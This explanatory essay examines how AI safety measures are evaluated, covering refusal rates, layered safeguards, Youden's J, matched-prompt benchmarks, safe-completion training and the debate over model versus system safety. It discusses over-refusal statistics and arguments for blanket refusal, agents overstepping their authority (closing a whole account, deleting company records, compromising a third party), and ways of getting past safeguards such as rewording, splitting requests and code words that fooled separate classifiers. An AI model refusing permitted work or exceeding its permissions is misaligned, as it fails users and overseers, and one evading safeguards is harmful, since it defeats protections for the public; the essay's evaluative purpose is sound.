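# Judging AI Safety Measures by Their Effects in Deployed Systems

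## What is a safety intervention, and what does a refusal rate count?

People use AI models to write software, study for exams and ask about their health. A few try to use them to break into computers or make weapons, and some people are harmed by following a model's advice. Developers respond with safety interventions. A safety intervention is any change meant to reduce harm from an AI model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, sending risky requests to a weaker model, or limiting who has access.

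To show that an intervention works, developers usually give the model a set of test prompts and report its refusal rate, the share of those prompts that it declines to answer. The rate takes little effort to measure, and a single percentage makes models easy to rank. But most people want to know whether fewer people come to harm once the model is in use, and the refusal rate is several steps removed from that outcome.

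One of those steps is from a model to a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 900 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They proposed that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the website *AI Act Documents*, makes the same distinction. A deployed system, in the wide sense, also includes the prompts, tools and filters around the model and the people and software that work with it.

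The distinction between a model and the system built around it matters in practice. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, point out that a self-driving car is not safe just because its model scores well at recognising objects during parking, since the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. A Chinese court drew the same distinction when it convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed the app rather than the underlying model because, as Sun and colleagues recount, components of the app had drawn out the behaviour.

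Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two products with identical model parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted users. If the two treat the same request differently, the cause is the system around the model.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a person pastes in part of a web server's code and asks for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it. A tester hired by the server's owner and a thief could both send this request in the same words. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both publish accounts of the layers of safeguards they apply to such requests. There are roughly six layers, though the companies arrange them differently and not every system has all of them.

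The account check comes first. Security professionals can apply for wider access than the public has, and Anthropic asks applicants to give details of their organisation, describe their security work and attest to the security controls they have in place. The level of access can greatly change how many tasks a model completes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests the model completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, one that demonstrates a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

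An input classifier comes next. Classifiers are smaller automated models that label requests or answers as allowed or blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers on the Fable models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The pasted server code could therefore trigger a block even if the typed question were harmless. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and sends those to a slower, more thorough one.

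If nothing blocks the request, it reaches the model. Through refusal training, the developer has taught the model to decline certain requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. What the model refuses can vary by user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting in which the model refuses a broader range of security questions from accounts the company assesses as higher-risk.

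The system then checks the answer. One of OpenAI's classifiers uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it writes. If their pattern suggests harmful content, the system holds back the text while a separate check decides whether to release it. Anthropic used to judge inputs and outputs separately, so code words could hide harmful content. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless it is read with a question that uses the phrase to mean chemical reagents. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the question.

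A request can be blocked without being refused. On the Fable models, most blocked requests go to a less capable model, which is called fallback, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The request for an exploit would go to Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and might also block it. Fallback does not apply to attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

The last layer is a review of the logs after the event. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review its activity more deeply, sometimes by hand, and then restrict or ban the account. This review can find patterns that aren't visible in any single message, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together.

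Of these six layers, only refusal training changes the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats this training as the first line of defence but notes that it does not yet stop all misuse. It describes separate monitors on inputs and outputs as standard for the most advanced models. Multiplying the layers' error rates would wrongly assume that the layers fail independently. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors catch requests the model would refuse anyway more often than those it would answer.

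### The basic measures

Requests are harmful or harmless, and the system answers or refuses them. That gives four cases.

| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Miss (a successful attack, if the answer is harmful) | Correct refusal |
| **Harmless request** | Correct answer | False refusal |

A refusal rate is the share of a given set of prompts that a model refuses, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were in the set. A high rate is good on harmful prompts, but every refusal of a harmless prompt is a false refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. It can be lower than the share that get any answer, because a model may respond safely, for example with general information or advice to seek help.

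A report has to give both rows, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the top one. The biosecurity group SecureBio measured both for Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more of the benign requests (4.7% compared with 1%).

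A refusal rate also depends on which safety layers were switched on. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, for attack success rates of 8.5% and 41%. These tests measured the strength of only one layer, the model itself, without the classifiers that an attacker would meet in the product.

Fallback is hard to count as either a refusal or an answer, because the person gets a response, but a weaker one from a different model. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, faced this problem with Claude Fable 5 and published two sets of scores, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. One set included the fallback model's answers, so its scores are closer to what a user of the whole system would get. The other counted every refusal as a failure, so its scores are closer to what Fable itself would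 deliver.

### Why the mix of requests matters

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. (These figures are invented; developers rarely publish the true share of harmful requests.) It would refuse 95 of the harmful requests and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. In a test of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, the same model would refuse 475 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones.

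| | In use: 1,000,000 requests, 100 harmful | In a test: 1,000 prompts, 500 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 95 | 475 |
| Harmful, answered | 5 | 25 |
| Harmless, refused | 49,995 | 25 |
| Harmless, answered | 949,905 | 475 |
| False refusals per correct refusal | about 526 | about 0.05 |

In the test, 19 out of 20 refusals are correct. In use, fewer than one in 500 is. Nothing about the model has changed. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the refusal rate on harmful requests and *f* the rate on harmless ones, the number of false refusals for each correct one is

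(1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/*r*.

The second factor depends on the model and is about 0.053 in both columns, while the first depends on the traffic and rises from 1 in the test to 9,999 in use. When harmful requests are rare, small changes in *f* affect far more people than large changes in *r*. With SecureBio's figures and the same invented traffic, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests per million and about 37,000 more harmless ones. The 37,000 is probably too high for ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, but even a much lower number would far exceed 17.

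A safeguard can be justified even at a ratio of 526 to 1, because a false refusal may mean a minute of rewording, while one of the 95 might have been a step towards an epidemic. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users and accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. To judge whether such a trade-off is a good one, we need to know how much harm the correct refusals prevented and how much the false ones caused, and the table gives neither figure.

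Test sets also differ from real traffic in difficulty. OpenAI built its main set of safety prompts around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses and compare versions of a model, but it does not show how often the deployed system fails.

### From a refusal to an outcome

Return to the person who wanted an exploit, and suppose the system refused. Whether the refusal prevented any harm depends on four further things.

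In a test set, somebody has labelled each prompt as harmful or harmless in advance. In use, the text alone may not settle the question, because a hired security tester and a thief can send the same prompt. Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A prompt labelled harmless can also get an answer that is harmful for some of the people who might send it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models. Without any information about the user, the judge rated the answers at about 5 out of 7, "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers at about 3, "somewhat unsafe". The exact scores depend on the judge and its instructions, but the drop appeared for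 all three models and both topics.

A refusal rate does not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. A model that finds it today gives none, because every scanner detects it. A table of refusals would record both cases the same way, because the model's output is the same.

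A person who is refused may find another way to get the answer. They might reword the question or break it into pieces that each look innocent. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A refused user might also turn to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control.

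Most attempts at serious crime need more than one useful answer from a model. OpenAI worries less about a single biological answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, whether a model gives or refuses a single answer may have little effect on whether anyone is harmed.

Invented numbers again illustrate how few correct refusals may prevent harm. Of the 95 people the model correctly refused, suppose 60 meant harm and the rest were testers or curious. For 20 of the 60, the answer would have offered something they could not easily get elsewhere. Fifteen of those 20 get it anyway, by rewording the request or using a model that is nearly as good. Of the remaining five, one would have gone on to hurt somebody. On these assumptions, the 95 refusals prevent one harm. On other assumptions they would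 prevent thirty, or none, and the refusal rate would still be 95%. The number of harms prevented depends on the counterfactual, what would have happened without the intervention, and test prompts provide no information about that.

False refusals can also cause harm. If the person refused was a hired tester, the security flaw may stay open until a thief finds it. Some harm begins without a harmful request, as in the Hugging Face incident, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems.

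A refusal rate omits three outcomes that bear directly on harm. One is the missed detection, in which a system built to find threats or harmful items fails to flag a real one. Misses are easy to count in a test, where the items are already labelled, but in deployment nobody labels the traffic, and a harmful request that got past every safeguard looks in the logs like any other answered request. A refusal can also cause a miss. If a company uses a model to examine suspicious files and the model declines to examine one because it contains attack code, the threat stays in place, but a test that labelled the file harmful would score the refusal as correct.

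Second, a refusal rate omits workarounds, in which a person whom the system has refused gets the same help from it by softening the wording, asking in smaller steps or opening a new account. If the system refuses someone three times and then answers, the refusal rate per prompt is 75%, even though the person got all the help they wanted.

The third is displacement, in which harm or misuse moves to another tool, place or form after a safeguard blocks it. The developer has difficulty detecting this because its logs stop when the person leaves. Someone who gave up the plan leaves the same record as someone who carried it out with a different model.

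## Does refusing more make a model safer?

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, let alone to what happens after it answers. A better test of that ability requires harmful and harmless prompts that are otherwise alike.

### Refusals on matched prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts of this kind, all about protein design. They come in sets of three that share a task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ only in the target. In the benign version, the target is a human protein. In the borderline version, it is a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The third version is dual-use, meaning the work has both legitimate and harmful applications, and its target is a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled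 pathogens.

In May 2026, 19 models each received every prompt five times, and a panel of AI judges labelled the answers. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's high refusal rate doesn't make it the safest of the 19, because it refused benign prompts almost as often (91.5%) as dual-use prompts (95.3%).

### Youden's J

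Weidener and colleagues therefore also scored the models with Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. It combines the two kinds of correct response:

*J* = share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1.

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random scores 0. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

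Take two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Overall refusal rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 85% | 0.90 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.10 |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | 37.5% | 0.70 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.65 |

Model A refuses more than twice as often as Model B but is much worse at telling the prompts apart. There were similar reversals among the real models. In the table below, the first *J* counts the dual-use prompts as harmful, and the second uses 15 extra prompts with openly harmful aims.

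| Model | Overall refusal rate | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | *J*, dual-use | *J*, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

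xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* of all 19 models on both versions, although it refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7.

Whether that makes Grok the safer model depends on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one, because *J* gives the two errors equal weight. Opus 4.7 refused 18.3 percentage points more of the dual-use prompts and 73.6 points more of the benign ones, a gap about four times as large. In the last section's hypothetical traffic, with 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one, answering a harmful request would have to be about 40,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one before Opus 4.7 was the better model. Some people would accept that ratio for requests that might help someone start an epidemic.

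Opus 4.7 is no better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, under any such weighting. Both models refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign ones. It may have improved only on the borderline prompts, where refusals rose from 91.9% to 96.2%, but no expert has judged whether those refusals were right.

Gemini's results also differ between the two *J* columns. It does poorly in the first but comes second of the 19 in the other. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate purpose, such as a drug search, so refusing them may be a mistake. Someone who thinks models should help scientists study toxins would therefore prefer the second column, while someone who thinks the risk is too great would prefer the first.

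Gemini gave hedged or partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, and eight other models did so for at least 10% of them. Such an answer could be a full protocol with a disclaimer or a few harmless generalities, and neither the refusal rate nor *J* distinguishes between the two.

The Claude scores may partly reflect a filter in front of the model, like the later biology filters on Fable 5, because nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way. Weidener and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, so a determined attacker might still jailbreak a model with a high *J*.

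### Do models that refuse more give fewer harmful answers?

RefusalBench covered one field of science. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran a broader audit in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, testing 21 open-weight models on four public sets of prompts, which include hate speech, neutral text about social groups and harmless questions that sound dangerous ("How do I kill a Python process?"). For each model they measured how many harmless prompts it refused and how many toxic prompts got an unsafe answer. The correlation between the two was −0.03, practically zero, so models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to give fewer unsafe answers.

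As expected, some models that refused more harmless prompts also gave fewer unsafe answers. On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 29.7%. But Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% and gave unsafe answers to 0.2%.

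Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models from one family behave alike across versions, and that the developer's training choices matter more than a model's size. The evidence is thin because they had few versions per family and the differences between families were not statistically significant. Llama's false refusal rate on the hate-speech prompts rose from 6.6% to 17.1% and then fell to 8.6% over three versions.

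Even if the correlation across models is zero, making a single model refuse more can reduce how often it fully answers legitimate prompts. *OPIUM* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers strengthened refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adjusting its activations. Attack success fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to legitimate prompts also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more selective adjustment raised full answers to 61.3% but lowered attack success only to 27.5%.

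*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models that each controlled a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless ones rewritten from them. Across all the models, obeying harmful instructions was almost uncorrelated with refusing harmless ones (−0.10). Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. A likely explanation is that some developers' models are much better than others' at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and these differences hide, in the overall comparison, a trade-off that each developer still faces.

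A crude attempt to increase refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests without preventing harmful responses. Nakao and Takemoto added a safety reminder to the prompts of 17 models that had obeyed most harmful instructions. With the reminder, one of these, a small medical model named MedGemma 4B, refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%. At least 72% of its responses to harmful instructions still violated medical ethics.

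All these figures depend on AI judges, which identify harm less reliably than refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different families. Across models, the judges' estimates of false refusals had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of unsafe answers had a correlation of only 0.36. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that carried disclaimers or gave indirect help. Random error of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, so the link between refusing and safety may be somewhat stronger than −0.03 suggests. Such error is unlikely to explain models as far from the expected pattern as Airavata.

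### From refusals to safe-completions

If the danger lies in what an answer contains, a developer can train the model on the content of its answers rather than on when to refuse. OpenAI made this change with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training using two prompts that request the same technical figures for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had been trained to refuse, fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so a user could get the figures by changing the wording.

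Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason through OpenAI's written safety policy and then choose one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. One automated grader scores the safety of each answer, *s*, from 0 to 1. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is

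*r* = *h* × *s*.

The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is not very helpful. For a question about how thieves steal cars, using invented scores, step-by-step instructions might get 1 × 0 = 0 and a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Under the older training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

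Under OpenAI's rewritten policy on illegal activity, an answer counts as unsafe if it would materially help someone do harm. The model should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to hurt people, even if the information they ask for is general.

Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity drawn from ChatGPT traffic.

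| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence about the training, and it showed a small gain in safety and a large one in helpfulness. AI graders also scored the models on a wider set of about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, they found safer answers to dual-use prompts and about the same safety on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But those two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so the safety training may account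 for only part of the increase.

The AI graders' helpfulness scores favour the new method partly because of the scale they used. On this scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, and a response that adds safety advice gets 2. Some of the gain of more than a full point on malicious prompts must come from that rule. The human preferences are more convincing because the reviewers compared whole answers without such a scale.

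Yuan and colleagues also measured how harmful the remaining failures were, which a refusal rate doesn't show. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI has kept to this approach. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's main measure on difficult prompts is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy, whether or not it refuses. OpenAI also reports false refusals.

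OpenAI also still trains its models to refuse jailbreaks and requests from accounts it considers risky. Some researchers combine the two ideas. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the decision to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the response.

### Why developers still report refusal rates

Refusal rates are easy to measure, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes an expert or a very good grader. For the 15 openly harmful prompts, Weidener and colleagues used a simple program that looks for phrases typical of refusals. On 150 other answers, the program agreed with their panel of AI judges 97.3% of the time.

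Refusal rates are also repeatable, so they are useful for detecting change. Weidener and colleagues fixed their prompts before testing any model and compared three versions of Claude Opus on 703 matched trials. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in only six trials. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differed in 113, and the newer model refused in 112 of those. A developer who ran the same prompts on every version would notice such a shift before release, without estimating any harm.

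A very low refusal rate on openly harmful prompts is a useful warning in itself. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts. But a low rate does not prove that a system is dangerous. One drug-discovery agent in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) refused only 8.7% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 1.3%.

Comparisons over time work only if everything else stays fixed. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). Refusal rates for the three models not made by Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because one prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. Tests also become too easy. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts that all its models already handled safely. For Astra, it warned that scores were generally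 not comparable with those in earlier reports.

Automated counts of refusals can also be badly wrong. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a small AI judge labelled 218,901 answers from 26 models as refusals, but a screen that the researchers had checked against human readers marked 36.5% of those answers as probably not refusals.

### What a better score still leaves out

Youden's *J* corrects for false refusals, and the safe completion rate is based on what the answer contains. Neither measures uplift, because both score text that nobody has tried to use. When OpenAI's grader rates an answer as moderately harmful, it uses only the conversation to estimate how likely real harm is. *J* also gives the same weight to a false refusal that wastes a minute and one that leaves a cyberattack undetected.

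Agents are harder to judge by their refusals because they act through software tools as well as writing answers. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that scoring an agent by whether it refuses or complies omits whether it stayed within its authority. Suppose someone asks an agent to cancel one subscription and it closes the whole account. The request was harmless and the agent was right to accept it, so a test of refusals would record a success. OpenAI's tests for Astra cover part of this gap by grading the agent's actions as well as its final message.

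Testing a model without its safeguards can also give a misleading picture of the deployed product. OpenAI ran its main safe completion tests on Astra without its safeguards and reported that it was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. In SecureBio's biology tests, with the safeguards on, Astra refused more benign requests than GPT-5.6 Sol had. The two sets of prompts differ, so the safeguards may not fully explain the difference in results, but a biologist using Astra would be using it with the safeguards on.

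## Is safety a property of the model or of the system around it?

Scoring a model's answers more carefully helps only if the harm depends on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most misuse depends instead on what people do with an answer. Engineers of safety-critical software had long held a similar view about accidents. Others reply that the model is sometimes the best place to prevent harm.

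### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has three premises:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who is asking and what they plan to do.
2. The model does not have those facts, and a person with bad intentions can leave them out or lie about them.
3. A model that cannot tell a harmful request from an innocent one has to help with both or refuse both.

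If all three hold, no amount of training can block this kind of misuse without also blocking legitimate use.

Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. The only way to make sure a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write any emails.

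Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context separately. The problem can also arise without malice. A model asked to solve an equation has no way to determine whether the equation is somebody's homework.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument about biological weapons. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it didn't help. They took this to show that the approach fails, but in some fields a developer may decide that refusing nearly everything is justified, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Claude Fable 5.

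Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their rule that safety is not a property of the model. They withdrew the exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. But they added that refusing to generate any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

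They grant two exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. The other is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats. They also set aside harm from trusting a model's wrong legal or medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked whether a capable enough AI could escape the dilemma by finding advice that helps only people with good intentions. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, it declined. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asked what to look out for. The model listed the strategies, with examples of how each might sound, so someone who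 wanted to use them could get the list by sending the second prompt.

They then modelled the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a simple version, treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets all the treasure. Otherwise they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells both, they both go to the right place and get half each, the same as without advice.

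Their main theorem covers a much broader class of these games. It shows that three things cannot all be true:

- the AI always gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy;
- the AI at least sometimes leaves the attacker unable to work out his;
- the AI's advice is equally available to both.

The proof relies on the fact that anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's best strategy just by solving a set of linear equations. Advice that is good enough for the defender is therefore good enough for any attacker with at least as much computing power.

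The theorem does not rule out a compromise. Mattsson and colleagues describe games in which revealing part of the information helps the defender and gives the attacker nothing. When they asked Opus 5.5 for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it suggested keeping notes and talking to a manager, advice that is more useful to a victim than to a bully. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers judge security requests by several dimensions of attack and defence instead of by topic.

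A developer can also find out who is asking, for example by vetting security professionals before giving them wider access. This changes the system around the model, where Narayanan and Kapoor think most defences belong. They recommend protecting the places where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means using email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour reviewing an account's past activity, because hundreds of queries, and perhaps an actual attack, are better evidence of someone's purpose than a single prompt.

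### The engineers' view

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise in complex systems. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but safety depends on how all the parts work together, including the people and the rules they follow.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied Leveson's lessons to AI. A later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), gives two examples of safety depending on more than a model's accuracy. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. If someone uses a facial recognition system to single out a persecuted group, greater accuracy makes the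 system more harmful.

Software that predicts where crime will happen shows that a system can be unsafe even when each part works correctly. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the records list 11 past crimes in one and 10 in the other. The software sends the patrol to the first neighbourhood, where officers record the crimes they see. Those records go back into the software and widen the gap, so the patrol returns every day. Every record is accurate and the software follows the data correctly, yet one neighbourhood gets all the police and the other gets none. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2018 study of this feedback loop. Dobbe adds that making the model's predictions "fair" would not solve the problem if police practice itself is biased, because that practice produces the data for the next model.

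Engineers try to prevent such results by first identifying hazards. A hazard is a state of the system, such as two aircraft flying too close together, that would lead to an accident if outside conditions were bad enough. The engineers turn each hazard into a rule the system must never break, then decide whether software, an operator or an institution should enforce it. Requirements for the AI model come from this process. In Dobbe's view, nobody can write them sensibly without knowing how people will use the model.

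*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a high score on a safety benchmark describes only one component of a system. (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.) *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that a system can do what its developer intended and still be unsafe, because what the developer intended may itself harm other people.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go furthest in treating safety as a property of the system. They want engineers to stop trying to align AI models and instead build systems that use AI safely, treating the model as an untrusted black box and checking its outputs from outside. But they admit that when a language model performs most of the system's functions, the checker will probably need to be an AI too. Engineers would then still have to assess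 how well that model behaves.

The engineering approach works best when a system has a definite purpose. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" safety to mean safety in a particular setting, such as that of a self-driving car on a given type of road. Researchers who study general-purpose models mostly work on "upstream" safety, such as whether a model could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. Those concerns apply to every product built on the model.

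### When the model is the right place to act

Two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. Choosing between them takes judgement, Cullen argues, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The two essays are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also write that aligning models is useful, and Cullen accepts that many safeguards belong elsewhere. They still disagree about which harms should be addressed in the model and which outside it.

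Whether safety is a property of the model or of the system depends partly on where the fault lies. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes a company's accounts. The model misread the task, and someone had given it permission to delete them. Removing that permission is the surer fix for that company, but training the model to interpret such requests better would also help every other company that uses it.

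The answer also depends on who runs the system. The developer of an open-weight model cannot force anyone to keep a filter switched on, so refusal training may be the only safeguard that stays with the model when others run it. Even that protection is weak, because users can remove safety training from such models fairly easily, according to research that Großmann cites.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses models built for the purpose, so it rules out an efficient outside filter that works reliably for every model, but it does not show that today's filters fail.

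Developers work on both the model and the system around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI then trained the model further and added monitoring around it.

### Catastrophes are too rare to wait for

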